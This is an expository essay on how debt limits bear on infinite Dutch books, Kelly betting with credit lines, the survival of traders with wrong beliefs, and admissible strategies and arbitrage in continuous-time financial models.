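If the parties settle all the bets together, the agent needs only 1 dollar, but her opponent needs unlimited funds because he must be able to pay a prize of any size. He is much like the doubling gambler, who almost always wins a dollar but occasionally loses a very large sum. With 1,000 dollars he can offer only the first six bets, and he loses 6 dollars on average.

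If the agent has to cover each of McGee's bets separately, her bankroll limits how many she can take. With 100 dollars she can cover the first four, which require 49 dollars, but not the fifth, which could lose another 80. If she values money linearly, she does best to take those four. She does not have to accept every finite set of the bets, because she cannot afford most of them. The blog post *Trust in Bayes* says that however many of the bets someone takes, she can always take one more, but this is false if her bankroll is finite and she must cover each bet separately.

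*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) gives a reply that also works for an agent with unlimited money. Suppose Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve may take as many as she likes, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any given piece gets her more apple, whatever she does about the others, but taking them all is plainly a bad choice. When Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should compare whole sets of pieces, and she can take a million and stop. An agent facing McGee's bets can likewise take any finite number of them.

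The apple is finite, so a limit on wealth would not remove this puzzle. The puzzle also gets harder if Eve decides about one piece at a time and cannot bind herself to a plan. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece if she is sure that taking a piece will not influence her later choices, and they blame her expulsion on her inability to commit herself.

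Another of their examples does need an unlimited supply of money. In an infinite line of friends numbered from zero, friend *n* hands *n* dollars to the friend before him. Everyone ends up a dollar ahead. Friend 5, for example, pays 5 dollars and receives 6. If the line stops at friend 99, he pays 99 dollars and receives nothing, which cancels the gains of the other 99.

Some infinite Dutch books work with very little money. Suppose someone thinks that a lottery is equally likely to pick any whole number. She gives each number a probability of zero, so for every number she will give away a ticket that pays a dollar if that number is picked. Exactly one ticket wins, so she loses a dollar. If she can settle all the tickets together, a bankroll of 1 dollar is enough. Her beliefs violate *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events must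 add up to the probability that one of them happens.

Lopez-Wild uses a theorem by the statistician David Freedman to distinguish this book from McGee's. The theorem allows an infinite series of bets only if a single limit applies to the agent's running total of gains and losses at every stage and in every outcome. Under that condition, an exploiter can make a Dutch book against anyone who violates countable additivity, but not against anyone who satisfies it. The limit has to apply to winnings as well as losses, because a debt limit of 1 dollar would still allow McGee's book, in which the agent's running total never falls below −1.

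Arntzenius and colleagues would still object to the lottery book. They argue that someone who finds each bet in an infinite set acceptable is not committed to accepting the whole set. The believer in the lottery could give away a million tickets and then stop. By her own reckoning this costs her nothing, and she is no longer certain to lose. Lopez-Wild replies that an agent can avoid all such books by obeying countable additivity, so it is irrational to remain open to them. They disagree about whether she must judge the tickets one at a time or as a whole, and the size of her bankroll does not settle that.

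## What happens to Kelly betting when debt is allowed?

Kelly betting needs only one small change to work with a finite debt limit, but with unlimited credit it no longer determines how much the bettor should stake. Both results follow from how a Kelly bettor chooses her stake.

Suppose she can bet at even money, as often as she likes, on a coin that lands her way with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, first considers two extreme plans. If she stakes everything each time, the probability that she is broke after *n* bets is 1 − *p*ⁿ. If she always makes the smallest possible bet, she minimises her chance of ruin but also her expected gain. A Kelly bettor takes a middle course and stakes a fixed fraction *f* of her current wealth. Each win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and each loss multiplies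 it by 1 − *f*, so the logarithm of her wealth changes on average by

g(*f*) = *p* log(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

per bet. The slope of this function is *p*/(1 + *f*) − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*). It is zero when *p*(1 − *f*) = (1 − *p*)(1 + *f*), which gives *f* = 2*p* − 1.

With a 60% chance of winning, she stakes 20% of her wealth, and its logarithm grows by about 0.020 per bet. At that rate her money doubles in about 34 bets. Larger stakes reduce the growth rate, which reaches zero at a stake of about 39%. If she stakes more than that, her wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run, even though every bet is in her favour.

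The term log(1 − *f*) rules out debt. A fall from 100 dollars to 1 dollar lowers the natural logarithm of a Kelly bettor's wealth by 4.6, a fall from 1 dollar to 1 cent lowers it by another 4.6, and so does every further hundredfold fall. The bettor therefore refuses even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, whatever the prize.

Some bets can cost more than the stake, as when an investor buys futures on credit. If each unit staked wins *b* with probability *p* and otherwise loses *a*, Thorp's formula for the best fraction is equivalent to *p*/*a* − (1 − *p*)/*b*. A loss then takes less than a fraction *p* of the bettor's wealth, so she stays out of debt. No positive stake is safe if a single loss has no upper limit. For example, someone who sells a borrowed share and must buy it back later loses more the higher the price goes. A Kelly bettor can take such a position only if she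 can close it before the loss reaches her total wealth.

### Adding a credit line

Now suppose a lender gives her an interest-free credit line of *D* dollars. If she has *W* dollars of her own, her bankroll is *W* + *D*, and she chooses the stake *s* that maximises

*p* log(*W* + *D* + *s*) + (1 − *p*) log(*W* + *D* − *s*).

The answer is *s* = (2*p* − 1)(*W* + *D*), the old formula with *W* + *D* in place of *W*. With 100 dollars of her own, a credit line of 100 and a 60% chance of winning, she stakes 40 dollars instead of 20. Four losses in a row would leave her owing about 18 dollars. At a net wealth of −50 she still bets 10 dollars, a fifth of the 50 that she has left. She never reaches −100, because each loss takes only a fifth of the remaining distance. (This assumes that she can bet fractions of a cent. If the smallest bet is 1 dollar, the formula gives a stake that she cannot make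 once she is less than 5 dollars from her limit.)

A stake of 40 dollars is 40% of her own money, slightly more than the 39% at which the money of a bettor without credit stops growing. Her money can still grow because she stakes a smaller percentage as she gets richer. With 900 dollars of her own she would stake 200, or 22%, and the percentage approaches 20% as her wealth increases.

The credit line gives her more to bet with, which magnifies both gains and losses, but it doesn't change the long-run growth rate. The log of *W* + *D* grows by 0.020 per bet on average, whatever *D* is. After 100 bets with 60 wins, she has about 749 dollars without credit and 1,398 with it. With only 50 wins, she has 13 dollars without credit and owes 74 with it.

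The bettor with the credit line has a 40% to 50% chance of being in debt at some point. For a Kelly bettor, the expected value of 1/(*W* + *D*) stays constant from bet to bet, because a win divides it by 1.2, a loss divides it by 0.8, and 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. The loss that first puts her in debt leaves *W* + *D* between 80 and 100 dollars, so 1/(*W* + *D*) is then 2 to 2.5 times its starting value. If she never goes into debt, it shrinks towards zero. For the average to stay at its starting value, the probability of debt must therefore be between 1/2.5 and 1/2. She gets out of debt again with probability one if the lender never calls in the loan.

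### Unlimited credit

As the debt limit rises, the Kelly bettor becomes less averse to risk. She accepts a coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100, with an expected gain of 5, only if *W* + *D* is more than 1,100 dollars. The last column of the table gives the sure gain or loss that she would value the same as this flip.

| Debt limit (dollars) | Stake on the 60% bet, with 100 dollars of her own | Value to her of the coin flip |
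|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −100 |
| 100 | 40 | −23.93 |
| 1,000 | 220 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,020 | 4.45 |
| 1 million | 200,020 | 4.99 |

The last column approaches the expected gain of 5 dollars because her utility becomes almost linear in her gain as her credit line grows. If *V* is *W* + *D* and *x* is her gain from a bet, we can write her utility as *V* log(1 + *x*/*V*), because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number changes none of her choices. This is almost equal to *x* when *V* is much larger than *x*. For any fixed list of bets with limited gains and losses, a large enough credit line therefore makes her value each bet at nearly its expected gain.

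With no debt limit, she becomes an expected-money maximiser and has no best stake. A stake of *s* dollars on the 60% coin gains 0.2*s* dollars on average, so a larger stake is always better. An expected-money maximiser with 100 dollars and no credit would bet all 100. She has no best stake because unlimited credit is combined with logarithmic utility. McDonald's investor, whose utility from a profit of *x* dollars is −2⁻ˣ, would stake about 29 cents on the same coin however much she could borrow.

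Even with a floor at zero, the logarithm limits the stake only when the bettor can lose money. Thorp describes two bets that offset each other and together make a sure profit, so the bettor's log wealth rises without limit as she stakes more. In December 1983 his investment partnership bought 330 million dollars' worth of shares in the old AT&T and sold short 332.5 million dollars' worth of the new AT&T and the seven regional companies split off from it. An investor following the Kelly formula would take as large a position as she could in trades like this, so the limit has to come from her lenders or the market.

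### What backs the credit line, and what it costs

Lenders usually offer credit because they expect the borrower to earn money later. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) lets traders owe up to the market value of all their future income, which is their natural debt limit. They never borrow that much, because doing so would leave them with nothing to consume, and the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Logarithmic utility has this property, so the Kelly bettor also stops short of her limit.

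Suppose a young worker has 10,000 dollars in savings and future earnings worth another 490,000 after living costs. If her lenders accept all of those earnings as backing, the formula gives a stake of 100,000 dollars on the 60% coin, ten times her savings. Each payday moves money from *D* to *W* and leaves their sum unchanged. If she might lose her job, only the earnings she is sure to receive can safely count towards *D*.

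The right stake also depends on whether the credit will still be available after a loss. A commenter under *Weird Things About Money* argued that the Kelly criterion exists because money compounds, and that it applies to anyone who expects many more bets, whatever their utility from spending. On that view, *W* + *D* is the right sum to use only if the bettor can stake all of it in later rounds. If the bank will cancel her credit line after her first loss, a stake of 40 dollars is too much.

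Interest makes the simple formula fail near the debt limit. At a net wealth of −50 and a limit of 100, the bettor stakes 10 dollars and gains 2 dollars on average. Interest of 2% per bet costs her 1 dollar, a fiftieth of the distance to her limit, which almost exactly cancels her growth of 0.020. At −90 she stakes 2 dollars and gains 40 cents on average, but owes 1.80 in interest. Even if she stopped betting, the interest would push her past the limit within six rounds. She can therefore use the formula only if the credit is interest-free or she has other income to pay the interest. Interest also reduces how much she can borrow against future earnings. Earnings of 100 dollars due in a year back a loan of 100 at zero interest but only 91 at 10%.

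An investor can also borrow while her net wealth stays positive. Thorp calculates how much someone who can adjust her holdings continuously should invest in the S&P 500 share index. The best amount is (*m* − *r*)/*s*² times her wealth, where *m* is the expected return, *r* the interest rate and *s* the standard deviation of returns. Thorp uses rough historical figures of 11%, 6% and 15% and gets a multiple of 2.22, so the investor borrows 1.22 dollars for each dollar of her own. If she has to pay 8% on the loan, the multiple falls to 1.33 and she borrows only 33 cents. Her growth rate is then 10% a year, hardly more than the 9.9% she would get without borrowing. At an interest rate of 8.75%, she would not borrow.

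The investor's net wealth stays positive in this model because prices never jump. If she holds 2.22 times her wealth in shares, she loses everything if prices suddenly fall by 45%. Thorp warns that being unable to adjust her holdings continuously becomes rapidly more dangerous as she borrows more.

### Do Kelly bettors end up with all the money?

Demski's post cites a theorem that Kelly bettors eventually dominate a diverse market. Thorp states a closely related result. If a Kelly bettor and a bettor with an "essentially different" strategy face the same bets, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the other's grows without bound with probability one. A strategy is essentially different if the expected gap in log wealth grows faster than the random variation around it.

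Commenters disputed what this implies. One imagined equal numbers of Kelly bettors and expected-money maximisers, each starting with 1 dollar and betting on separate coins that win 75% of the time. The maximisers bet everything and multiply their money by 1.5 per round on average, while the Kelly bettors bet half and average 1.25. With enough bettors, the maximisers as a group hold more money after any fixed number of rounds. If there are a million of each, about 3,170 maximisers still have money after 20 rounds, with just over a million dollars each. The maximisers then average 3,325 dollars per member, against 87 for the Kelly bettors.

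The result therefore depends on whether we let the number of rounds or the number of bettors grow first. For any fixed number of bettors, the Kelly bettors almost certainly win if the game lasts long enough, while for any fixed number of rounds, the maximisers almost certainly win if there are enough of them. But the number of maximisers required soon becomes absurdly large, since only one in about 3 trillion survives 100 rounds.

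Another commenter replied that the usual argument for Kelly betting assumes that everyone bets on the same events, such as the same horse races. If all the maximisers bet on one coin, they all go broke on the same toss, and the chance that they have any money after 20 rounds is 1 in 315. If the coins are separate, the bettors have good reason to trade shares in each other's bets. A Kelly bettor who spreads her money over thousands of independent coins runs little risk, so she can stake almost everything and also multiply her money by nearly 1.5 each round. The first commenter accepted this and limited the claim to bettors who cannot trade with each other. The reply seems right within a single market, because people there can usually trade.

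Both sides assumed that a maximiser who loses everything has to stop betting. With unlimited credit, she could keep betting alongside the Kelly bettors for ever. But in models where traders also earn an income, generous credit can ruin reckless traders rather than help them survive.

### How debt limits protect traders with wrong beliefs

Economists have studied a similar question about traders with wrong beliefs. According to the market selection hypothesis, which Milton Friedman proposed in 1953, such traders lose their money to better-informed ones and eventually stop affecting prices. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that this is broadly true when markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy a security that pays off in any particular state of the world. Whether a trader survives then depends only on her beliefs and patience.

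A trader's attitude to risk doesn't matter, so a Kelly bettor has no special advantage over an equally patient trader with the same beliefs. This doesn't contradict Thorp, because his bettors reinvest everything, while traders in an economy also decide how much to save. A cautious trader can make up for lower returns by saving more.

Comparing two equally patient traders, one with correct beliefs and one with wrong beliefs, shows why wrong beliefs ruin a trader. In complete markets, each trader buys consumption in every possible future until its price matches the value of an extra unit to them, weighted by how likely they think that future is. As events unfold that the trader with wrong beliefs thought less likely than the other did, an extra unit of consumption therefore becomes more and more valuable to him relative to her. Since total consumption is limited, his share must approach zero.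 The argument assumes that each extra unit of consumption is worth less than the one before, so it doesn't cover the expected-money maximisers, who value every dollar equally.

Blume and colleagues simulate an economy in which two types of trader share one unit of income per year. In one of two equally likely states, the first type gets two thirds and the second type gets one third, and in the other state the shares are reversed. The first type knows the odds are even, while the second type puts a 55% chance on the state in which his own income is low. Over 100 years, the second type's average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432, and his financial wealth falls from zero to −1.5, a debt of about three years of his income. He thinks he has just been unlucky and still expects to own everything in the end.

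The bettor can keep losing because he can pledge his future income. The debt limit in this economy is about 12 units, and at the model's interest rate of roughly 4%, interest on that debt would take his whole average income of half a unit a year. A tighter limit would cap how much he can lose. If he could owe no more than 2 units, interest would take about 0.08 a year, leaving him about 0.42 on average however badly he bet. Blume and colleagues also consider a tax on trading, but it only slows his losses and doesn't guarantee that he survives.

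In *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity*, Cao (2014) proves that every trader survives when nobody can pledge future wages. Traders can borrow only against an asset they own. If they default, they lose the asset but keep their wages and can start trading again at once. Living on wages alone is therefore always an option, and a trader never chooses a plan that she thinks is worse. She also cannot hope to consume more than the whole economy produces, which limits how much consumption she will give up today for future winnings.

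The proof guarantees only a very low level of consumption. Suppose a trader has logarithmic utility, values next year's utility at 96% of this year's, and always earns at least half of the economy's output. Cao's condition then guarantees her consumption of about one 17-millionth of her lowest wage. She may consume far more, but the theorem does not rule out a trader who gives up nearly all her consumption to speculate.

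Cao also finds that restricting credit can make traders with wrong beliefs rich. In a numerical example, some traders are too optimistic about the asset's returns. If nobody can borrow, the optimists save to buy more and more of it, which pushes up the price and adds to their wealth. If they can borrow against the asset, they take larger risks and end up with little financial wealth. In the published version, Cao (2018) concludes that stricter margin requirements, which reduce how much a trader can borrow against an asset, protect the optimists' wealth and make asset prices more volatile. This result comes from one calibrated economy, so it is less general than the proof that everyone survives.

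Having few assets to trade, like having a debt limit, can protect a trader with wrong beliefs. Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2014), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, compare a trader who knows how incomes behave with one who is still learning. In complete markets, the learner loses wealth. The abstract of an earlier version (Tsyrennikov, Sargent and Cogley, 2012) reports that when the only asset is a risk-free bond, the learner gets richer and the better-informed trader ends up at his debt limit. Cao attributes this to precautionary saving, since traders in that model can still pledge their future income. A trader who fears bad years saves more when he can't insure against them or bet on particular states.

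The same reversal occurs when Blume and colleagues allow their two types to trade only a bond and to owe at most 16 years' income. Over 100 years, the trader with the 55% belief now raises his average consumption from 0.492 to 0.526. But he is still slightly worse off than the first type, because he puts off so much of his consumption.

Blume and colleagues then let each type's belief vary between 45% and 55% and look for the combination of beliefs that hurts any one type most. In complete markets, the worst loss is equivalent to a permanent cut of about 6.5% in consumption, compared with an economy where everyone's beliefs are correct. In the bond economy, the worst loss is about 0.5%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the debt limit, because the bond economy also removes the securities that traders use to bet on particular states.

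## Which limits on losses rule out free money?

Models in mathematical finance usually let people trade at any moment, so a doubling gambler can fit infinitely many bets into an hour. She bets at noon, 12:30, 12:45 and so on, halving the wait after each loss.

A trader can make these bets in the Black–Scholes model, the standard model of share prices. The price moves continuously and at random, and she can turn any short stretch of movement into a bet of the size she wants by borrowing to hold more shares. Biagini and Černý (2009) explain in *Admissible Strategies in Semimartingale Portfolio Selection* that even this model contains arbitrage if traders may use every strategy whose profit can be defined mathematically. Harrison and Kreps (1979) drew attention to this problem in *Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets*. It arises because the set of allowed strategies is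 so large, not because of how the model describes share prices.

One way to make the game fair again is to let people trade only at a finite number of dates and to cap the size of each trade. But Walter Schachermayer points out in his survey *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* that virtually all applications need continuous trading. For example, a bank that copies an option by trading the underlying share has to keep adjusting its holding. Theorists therefore wanted a rule that allows such plans but excludes doubling. They call the plans that meet it *admissible strategies*.

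### Pricing probabilities

Suppose a share costs 100 dollars and will be worth either 120 or 90 tomorrow, and the interest rate is zero. If both outcomes are equally likely, the share is worth 105 on average, so buying it is a favourable bet. But if we give the higher price a probability of 1/3 and the lower one 2/3, the average is 100. These are *pricing probabilities*, which make every bet on the share fair, whether or not they match anyone's beliefs.

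They also give the price of an option to buy the share at 105. The option pays 15 dollars if the share rises and nothing if it falls, so its price is 15/3 = 5 dollars. Someone can get the same payoffs by borrowing 45 dollars and buying half a share for 50, which also costs her 5 dollars of her own money. If the option sold for 6 dollars, she could sell it, spend 5 dollars on the half share bought with the loan, and keep a dollar.

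When there are finitely many outcomes and trading dates, a market has no arbitrage if and only if it has pricing probabilities that give every possible outcome some chance. Harrison and Pliska proved this in 1981. Schachermayer traces the idea to earlier work on bets that allow no riskless profit, by Shimony and Kemeny in the tradition of de Finetti and Ramsey. The result closely resembles the Dutch-book argument, with traders in place of bettors.

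In continuous time, doubling makes a sure profit even when pricing probabilities exist, so their existence no longer rules out free money. A good rule for admissible strategies has to restore that connection.

### Limiting the stakes or the debt

An *integrability condition* limits the average size of a trader's bets. In a common version for coin tosses, the expected sum of her squared stakes must be finite. The doubling gambler reaches toss *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ and then stakes 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars, so for her this sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which is infinite.

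Suppose she multiplies her stake by 1.4 after each loss instead. The expected total is now 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 50, so the condition allows her plan. Her debt still has no upper limit, but her average profit is zero, so she gets no free money. A win on the first toss puts her 1 dollar ahead and a win on the second puts her 40 cents ahead, but if her first win comes later, she has lost money overall.

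So an integrability condition can rule out arbitrage without any debt limit. But a lender can't enforce it by looking at a trader's account, because whether the trader meets the condition depends on what she would stake after losing streaks that may never happen.

A lender can more easily enforce a rule that a trader's wealth never goes below zero. *Nonnegative Wealth, Absence of Arbitrage, and Feasible Consumption Plans* (Dybvig and Huang, 1988) shows that this rule rules out all arbitrage in models with pricing probabilities that work for every simple strategy. Fair bets cannot raise a trader's average wealth if her losses have a limit, so someone who starts with nothing and can't go below zero stays at zero.

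Dybvig and Huang also find that the rule still lets agents make the choices they would make under the standard integrability condition. One example is an investor who must finish with at least zero. Under the integrability condition, her wealth at any moment equals the average of her possible final wealth, weighted by the pricing probabilities. Since her final wealth is never negative, that average never falls below zero, even if no lender requires this.

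The nonnegative-wealth rule allows some extra plans, but nobody who prefers more money would want them. Schachermayer describes a "suicide strategy", in which a roulette player leaves her stake and all her winnings on the table until she loses. If she starts with 1 dollar, she is certain to lose it but can't lose more. She is in effect betting against the doubling gambler, so a limit on losses that prevents the gambler's sure profit still allows her sure loss.

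### A finite credit line

In 1994, Delbaen and Schachermayer adopted a looser rule, which allows a strategy if the trader's running loss never exceeds some fixed number *M*. Schachermayer interprets *M* as a finite credit line. It can be a thousand dollars for one strategy and a trillion for another, as for the traders in *Logical Induction*. The rule excludes doubling because its running loss can exceed any *M*.

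Even with this rule, the absence of arbitrage does not quite guarantee pricing probabilities. Suppose plan number *n* risks at most 1/*n* dollars for an even chance of gaining at least 1 − 1/*n*. Plan 100 then risks at most a cent for an even chance of at least 99 cents. No plan is an arbitrage, but the plans come arbitrarily close to one as *n* grows. Delbaen and Schachermayer call this a *free lunch with vanishing risk*. They prove that, if price jumps are suitably limited, a market has no such free lunch if and only if it has pricing probabilities. Under those probabilities, the share price is a fair game at least until it leaves any fixed range.

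Schachermayer (1992) had tried a similar condition, "no free lunch with bounded risk", which sets one absolute limit on losses for all strategies considered. According to his survey, this condition guarantees pricing probabilities when prices are continuous or when trading happens at an infinite sequence of separate dates. Outside these cases, Delbaen and Schachermayer found a market that meets the condition for trades at finitely many dates but has no pricing probabilities, so they needed to allow continuous trading to get a general theorem.

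A debt limit also fails to rule out free money if traders can see the future. Lukkarinen and Pakkanen (2016), in *Arbitrage without borrowing or short selling?*, consider a trader who knows how continuously moving prices will develop. They show that she can in theory become rich by trading continuously, even if she starts with nothing and may neither borrow nor sell borrowed shares.

In the Black–Scholes model, the constant limit rules out ordinary short sales, in which a trader sells a borrowed share and buys it back later. The share price has no maximum, so no *M* covers every possible loss unless she plans to close the trade at some set price. Jia-An Yan proposed a limit of *M*(1 + *S*) instead, where *S* is the current share price. With *M* = 1, the trader may be down 101 dollars when the share costs 100, and 1,001 when it costs 1,000. If she also owns one share and one dollar, she can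 always cover the loss.

Closing a short sale in time is harder when people can't trade continuously. Suppose a trader has 100 dollars and must never go bankrupt. If the share price can at most double before she can next trade, she can sell up to 100 dollars' worth of borrowed shares. If it can rise tenfold, she can sell only 11 dollars' worth. *The Geometry of Admissible Short Selling in Discrete-Time Stochastic Portfolio Theory* (2026) shows more generally that short selling without a risk of bankruptcy becomes impossible as the limits on market movements disappear.

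The same difficulty arises for shares that a trader has bought on credit. Suppose she has 10 dollars and wants to copy an option that costs 8 dollars and lets its holder buy a share for 100. If the share stands at 150 just before the option expires, she should hold one share and owe 98 dollars. This is safe if she can trade continuously, because she can sell as the price falls. If she can't trade again before the option expires, the price might drop to 40 and leave her owing 58 dollars after she sells the share. Although the chance of this may be tiny, a strict rule against negative final wealth forbids her to owe anything at her last trading date.

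Zame (2022), in *Asset Trading in Continuous Time*, shows that this problem can be quite general. In some cases, including ordinary Black–Scholes markets, no sequence of plans with separate trading dates approaches the continuous plan if every plan in the sequence must end with nonnegative wealth. Letting people trade infinitely often, at ever shorter intervals towards the end, may not help. Earlier papers got better results partly because they let the approximating plans end with negative wealth. Zame concludes that the continuous model lacks secure economic foundations. In the option example, however, a credit line of about 100 dollars would remove the difficulty, so much of the trouble comes from setting the floor exactly at zero.

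### An investor with no lowest wealth

An investor with logarithmic utility would respect some floor anyway because, as Biagini and Sirbu explain, she tolerates the loss of only a fixed amount. An investor with *exponential utility*, such as McDonald's investor, would not. Her utility from wealth *x* is −e^(−*x*/*R*), where *R* is a sum of money that measures her tolerance for risk, so it stays finite however large her debt is.

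Suppose she keeps *A* dollars in shares, whose expected return exceeds the interest rate by *m* and has a standard deviation of *s*. After *T* years, her gain from holding shares has a normal distribution with mean *AmT* and variance *A*²*s*²*T*. For an exponential investor, a normally distributed gain is worth as much as a sure gain equal to its mean minus its variance divided by 2*R*, which here is

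*AmT* − *A*²*s*²*T*/(2*R*).

The investor's best holding in shares is *A* = *Rm*/*s*², where *R* is her risk tolerance in dollars, *m* is the expected return on shares above the interest rate, and *s* is the standard deviation of that return. Her wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so she keeps the same sum in shares however rich or poor she is. Thorp's figures for the S&P 500 put *m* at 5% and *s* at 15%, so if *R* is 10,000 dollars, she holds 22,222 dollars in shares.

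Thorp's Kelly investor holds 2.22 times her wealth in shares and sells some as she gets poorer, whereas the exponential investor buys more. If prices fall by 10%, the exponential investor's shares are worth 20,000 dollars and she buys another 2,222 dollars' worth, on credit if necessary. If she starts with 10,000 dollars, and we ignore interest on her own money, she has a chance of about 1 in 2,300 of ending the year in debt and about 1 in 8 billion of owing more than 10,000. Her gains and losses follow a normal distribution, which has no lowest value, so no finite *M* covers all her possible losses.

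Delbaen and Schachermayer's rule excludes her plan even though it is not an arbitrage. She has a 37% chance of losing money on her shares in a year, and her average gain is zero under the pricing probabilities.

This exclusion makes almost no practical difference to her. With a loss limit of 20,000 dollars, she would have to stop about once in 4 billion years. But a limit of 30,000 would be slightly better for her, and one of 40,000 slightly better still, so no plan with a finite limit is best. This is a problem for a theorist who wants to describe her best choice.

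*Maximizing expected utility in the Arbitrage Pricing Model* (2015) allows even stranger portfolios in a market with infinitely many assets. The squares of an investor's holdings must have a finite sum, but the holdings need not. She could hold 1 unit of the first asset, 1/2 of the second, 1/3 of the third and so on. The squares add up to about 1.64, while the holdings add up to infinity. The paper accepts that some portfolios incur "infinite debts" because, unlike continuous-time markets, its market does not need a limit on losses to exclude arbitrage.

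### How fast must the pain of debt grow?

Schachermayer (2001), in *Optimal Investment in Incomplete Markets when Wealth may Become Negative*, extends the theory to investors whose utility is finite at every level of debt. He still starts from finite credit lines, and counts an outcome as attainable if investors who have them can get as close to its utility as they like, on average. In the previous example, plans that stop after losses of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 approach the exponential investor's best plan in this way.

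His proof moves the zero point of wealth, as in the case of Ann and Ben. He replaces the investor with a sequence of investors. The *n*th has the same utility as the original investor between −*n* and *n* but finds any wealth at or below −(*n* + 1) infinitely bad. Adding *n* + 1 to all her balances makes her an investor who can't have negative wealth, and earlier theorems cover that case. He then lets *n* grow without limit.

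This method needs the pain of debt to grow fast enough. Schachermayer compares the pain of the last dollar of debt with the average pain per dollar. If utility is *U*(*x*) and its slope is *U*′(*x*), the ratio is

*xU*′(*x*)/*U*(*x*),

and it must stay above some number greater than 1 as debt grows without limit. Suppose the pain of a debt equals its square. A debt of 100 dollars then causes 10,000 units of pain, an average of 100 per dollar, while the last dollar adds about 200. The ratio is 2 at every level of debt. For exponential utility it grows without limit.

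A utility function can fail this test even if the pain of each extra dollar of debt keeps growing without limit. If the pain of a debt *d* is *d* times its natural logarithm, the ratio is 1 + 1/log *d*. This is 1.14 at a debt of 1,000 dollars and 1.05 at a billion, and it approaches 1, the ratio for linear utility, as the debt grows. The condition therefore rules out investors who, when debts are huge, behave too much like expected-money maximisers, who have no best stake.

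Schachermayer adds a matching condition that, at great wealth, the last dollar must be worth substantially less than the average one. If both conditions hold and price jumps are suitably limited, the investor has a best plan. He gives examples in which important parts of the theory fail without these conditions.

### Wealth that is never expected to rise

Theorists also looked for a direct test of which plans without a floor are acceptable. One idea was to require the investor's wealth to be a fair game under every suitable set of pricing probabilities. Biagini and Černý report that this works well for exponential utility but excludes the best plan for some other utility functions. That plan is allowed if wealth only has to be a *supermartingale*, which means that its expected future value is never higher than its present value. A trader who starts with nothing then has an average final wealth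 of at most zero under the pricing probabilities, so she can't have an arbitrage.

In a Black–Scholes market, the rules treat four plans as follows:

| Rule | Doubling until a win | Letting 1 dollar ride until it is lost | Short sale held for a year | Constant sum in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrability condition | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Some finite credit line | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
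| Supermartingale | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The supermartingale rule also has a drawback, because it defines what an investor may do through pricing probabilities, which she never observes. *On Admissible Strategies in Robust Utility Maximization* (2011) describes a related problem for an investor who has several candidate models of the market and doesn't know which is true. If a plan's admissibility depends on the model, she doesn't know which plans are admissible either.

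Biagini and Černý's own definition uses only the actual probabilities. They start from simple plans, which trade at finitely many dates and, in the standard case, have limited gains and losses. Another plan is admissible if there is a sequence of simple plans whose wealth approaches that plan's wealth at every moment, and whose utility from final wealth approaches that plan's utility on average.

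Doubling shows why both requirements are necessary. If a gambler stops after at most *n* tosses, her wealth is very likely to match that of the unlimited doubler when *n* is large. But for McDonald's investor, the expected utility of these shortened plans moves further from that of unlimited doubling as *n* grows. No other sequence of simple plans can meet both requirements for doubling, because Biagini and Černý prove that the wealth of every admissible plan is a supermartingale under the pricing probabilities, and the wealth from doubling is not. They also prove that the best plan is admissible under mild conditions.

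Their definition doesn't require the modeller to choose a floor. An earlier approach limited losses to a multiple of some random quantity *W*. If *W* is constant, this is the finite credit line, and Yan's limit corresponds to *W* = 1 + *S*. But the best plan could still fall outside the limit or, when prices are badly behaved, depend on which *W* the modeller picked. *Convex duality and Orlicz spaces in expected utility maximization* (2017) extends the theory to investors who place no value on extra money above some level. For them, the simple plans need to match the investor's wealth closely only below that level.

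No rule has replaced the others. *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* (2026) uses a constant lower limit on gains, while *Mean Field Equilibrium Asset Pricing Models With Exponential Utility* (2026) uses an integrability condition.

### Limits that protect wrong prices

The restrictions so far are meant to stop traders from making a sure profit from fairly priced assets. But when prices are wrong, debt limits also restrain the traders who could correct them.

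*Losing Money on Arbitrages* (Liu and Longstaff, 2000) studies an investor who can profit from a gap between two prices that is certain to close by a known date. Suppose two bonds with identical payments cost 100 and 101 dollars. She buys ten of the cheaper bond and sells ten of the more expensive one, which brings in 10 dollars now and costs her nothing when the bonds mature. With no restrictions, she would do this without limit. But her lender requires collateral, called *margin*, equal to the 10 dollars it would cost her to close the position plus, say, another dollar for each pair of bonds. If the gap widens to 2 dollars before it closes, she has lost 10 dollars on paper and may have to close part of her position at a loss.

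Liu and Longstaff give the investor logarithmic utility, so her best position is a Kelly bet. It equals her wealth times the expected gain per pair, divided by the variance of that gain, up to the margin limit. Suppose she has 100 dollars, the gap is 50 cents with a year to go, and its volatility is 1 dollar a year. With an interest rate of 6% and their simplest assumption about how fast gaps close, she takes 53 pairs, although her margin would cover 100. If the gap is the same with half a year left, she takes the full 100.

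She holds back because the gap may widen before it closes. If she took all 100 pairs and the gap grew by 10 cents, she would lose 10 dollars and have to close 10 pairs just when the opportunity had improved. Liu and Longstaff find that even with the best plan, she can lose more than 75% of her money in the first quarter of the period. They suggest that investors shocked by hedge-fund losses in 1998 may have had unrealistic expectations of arbitrage.

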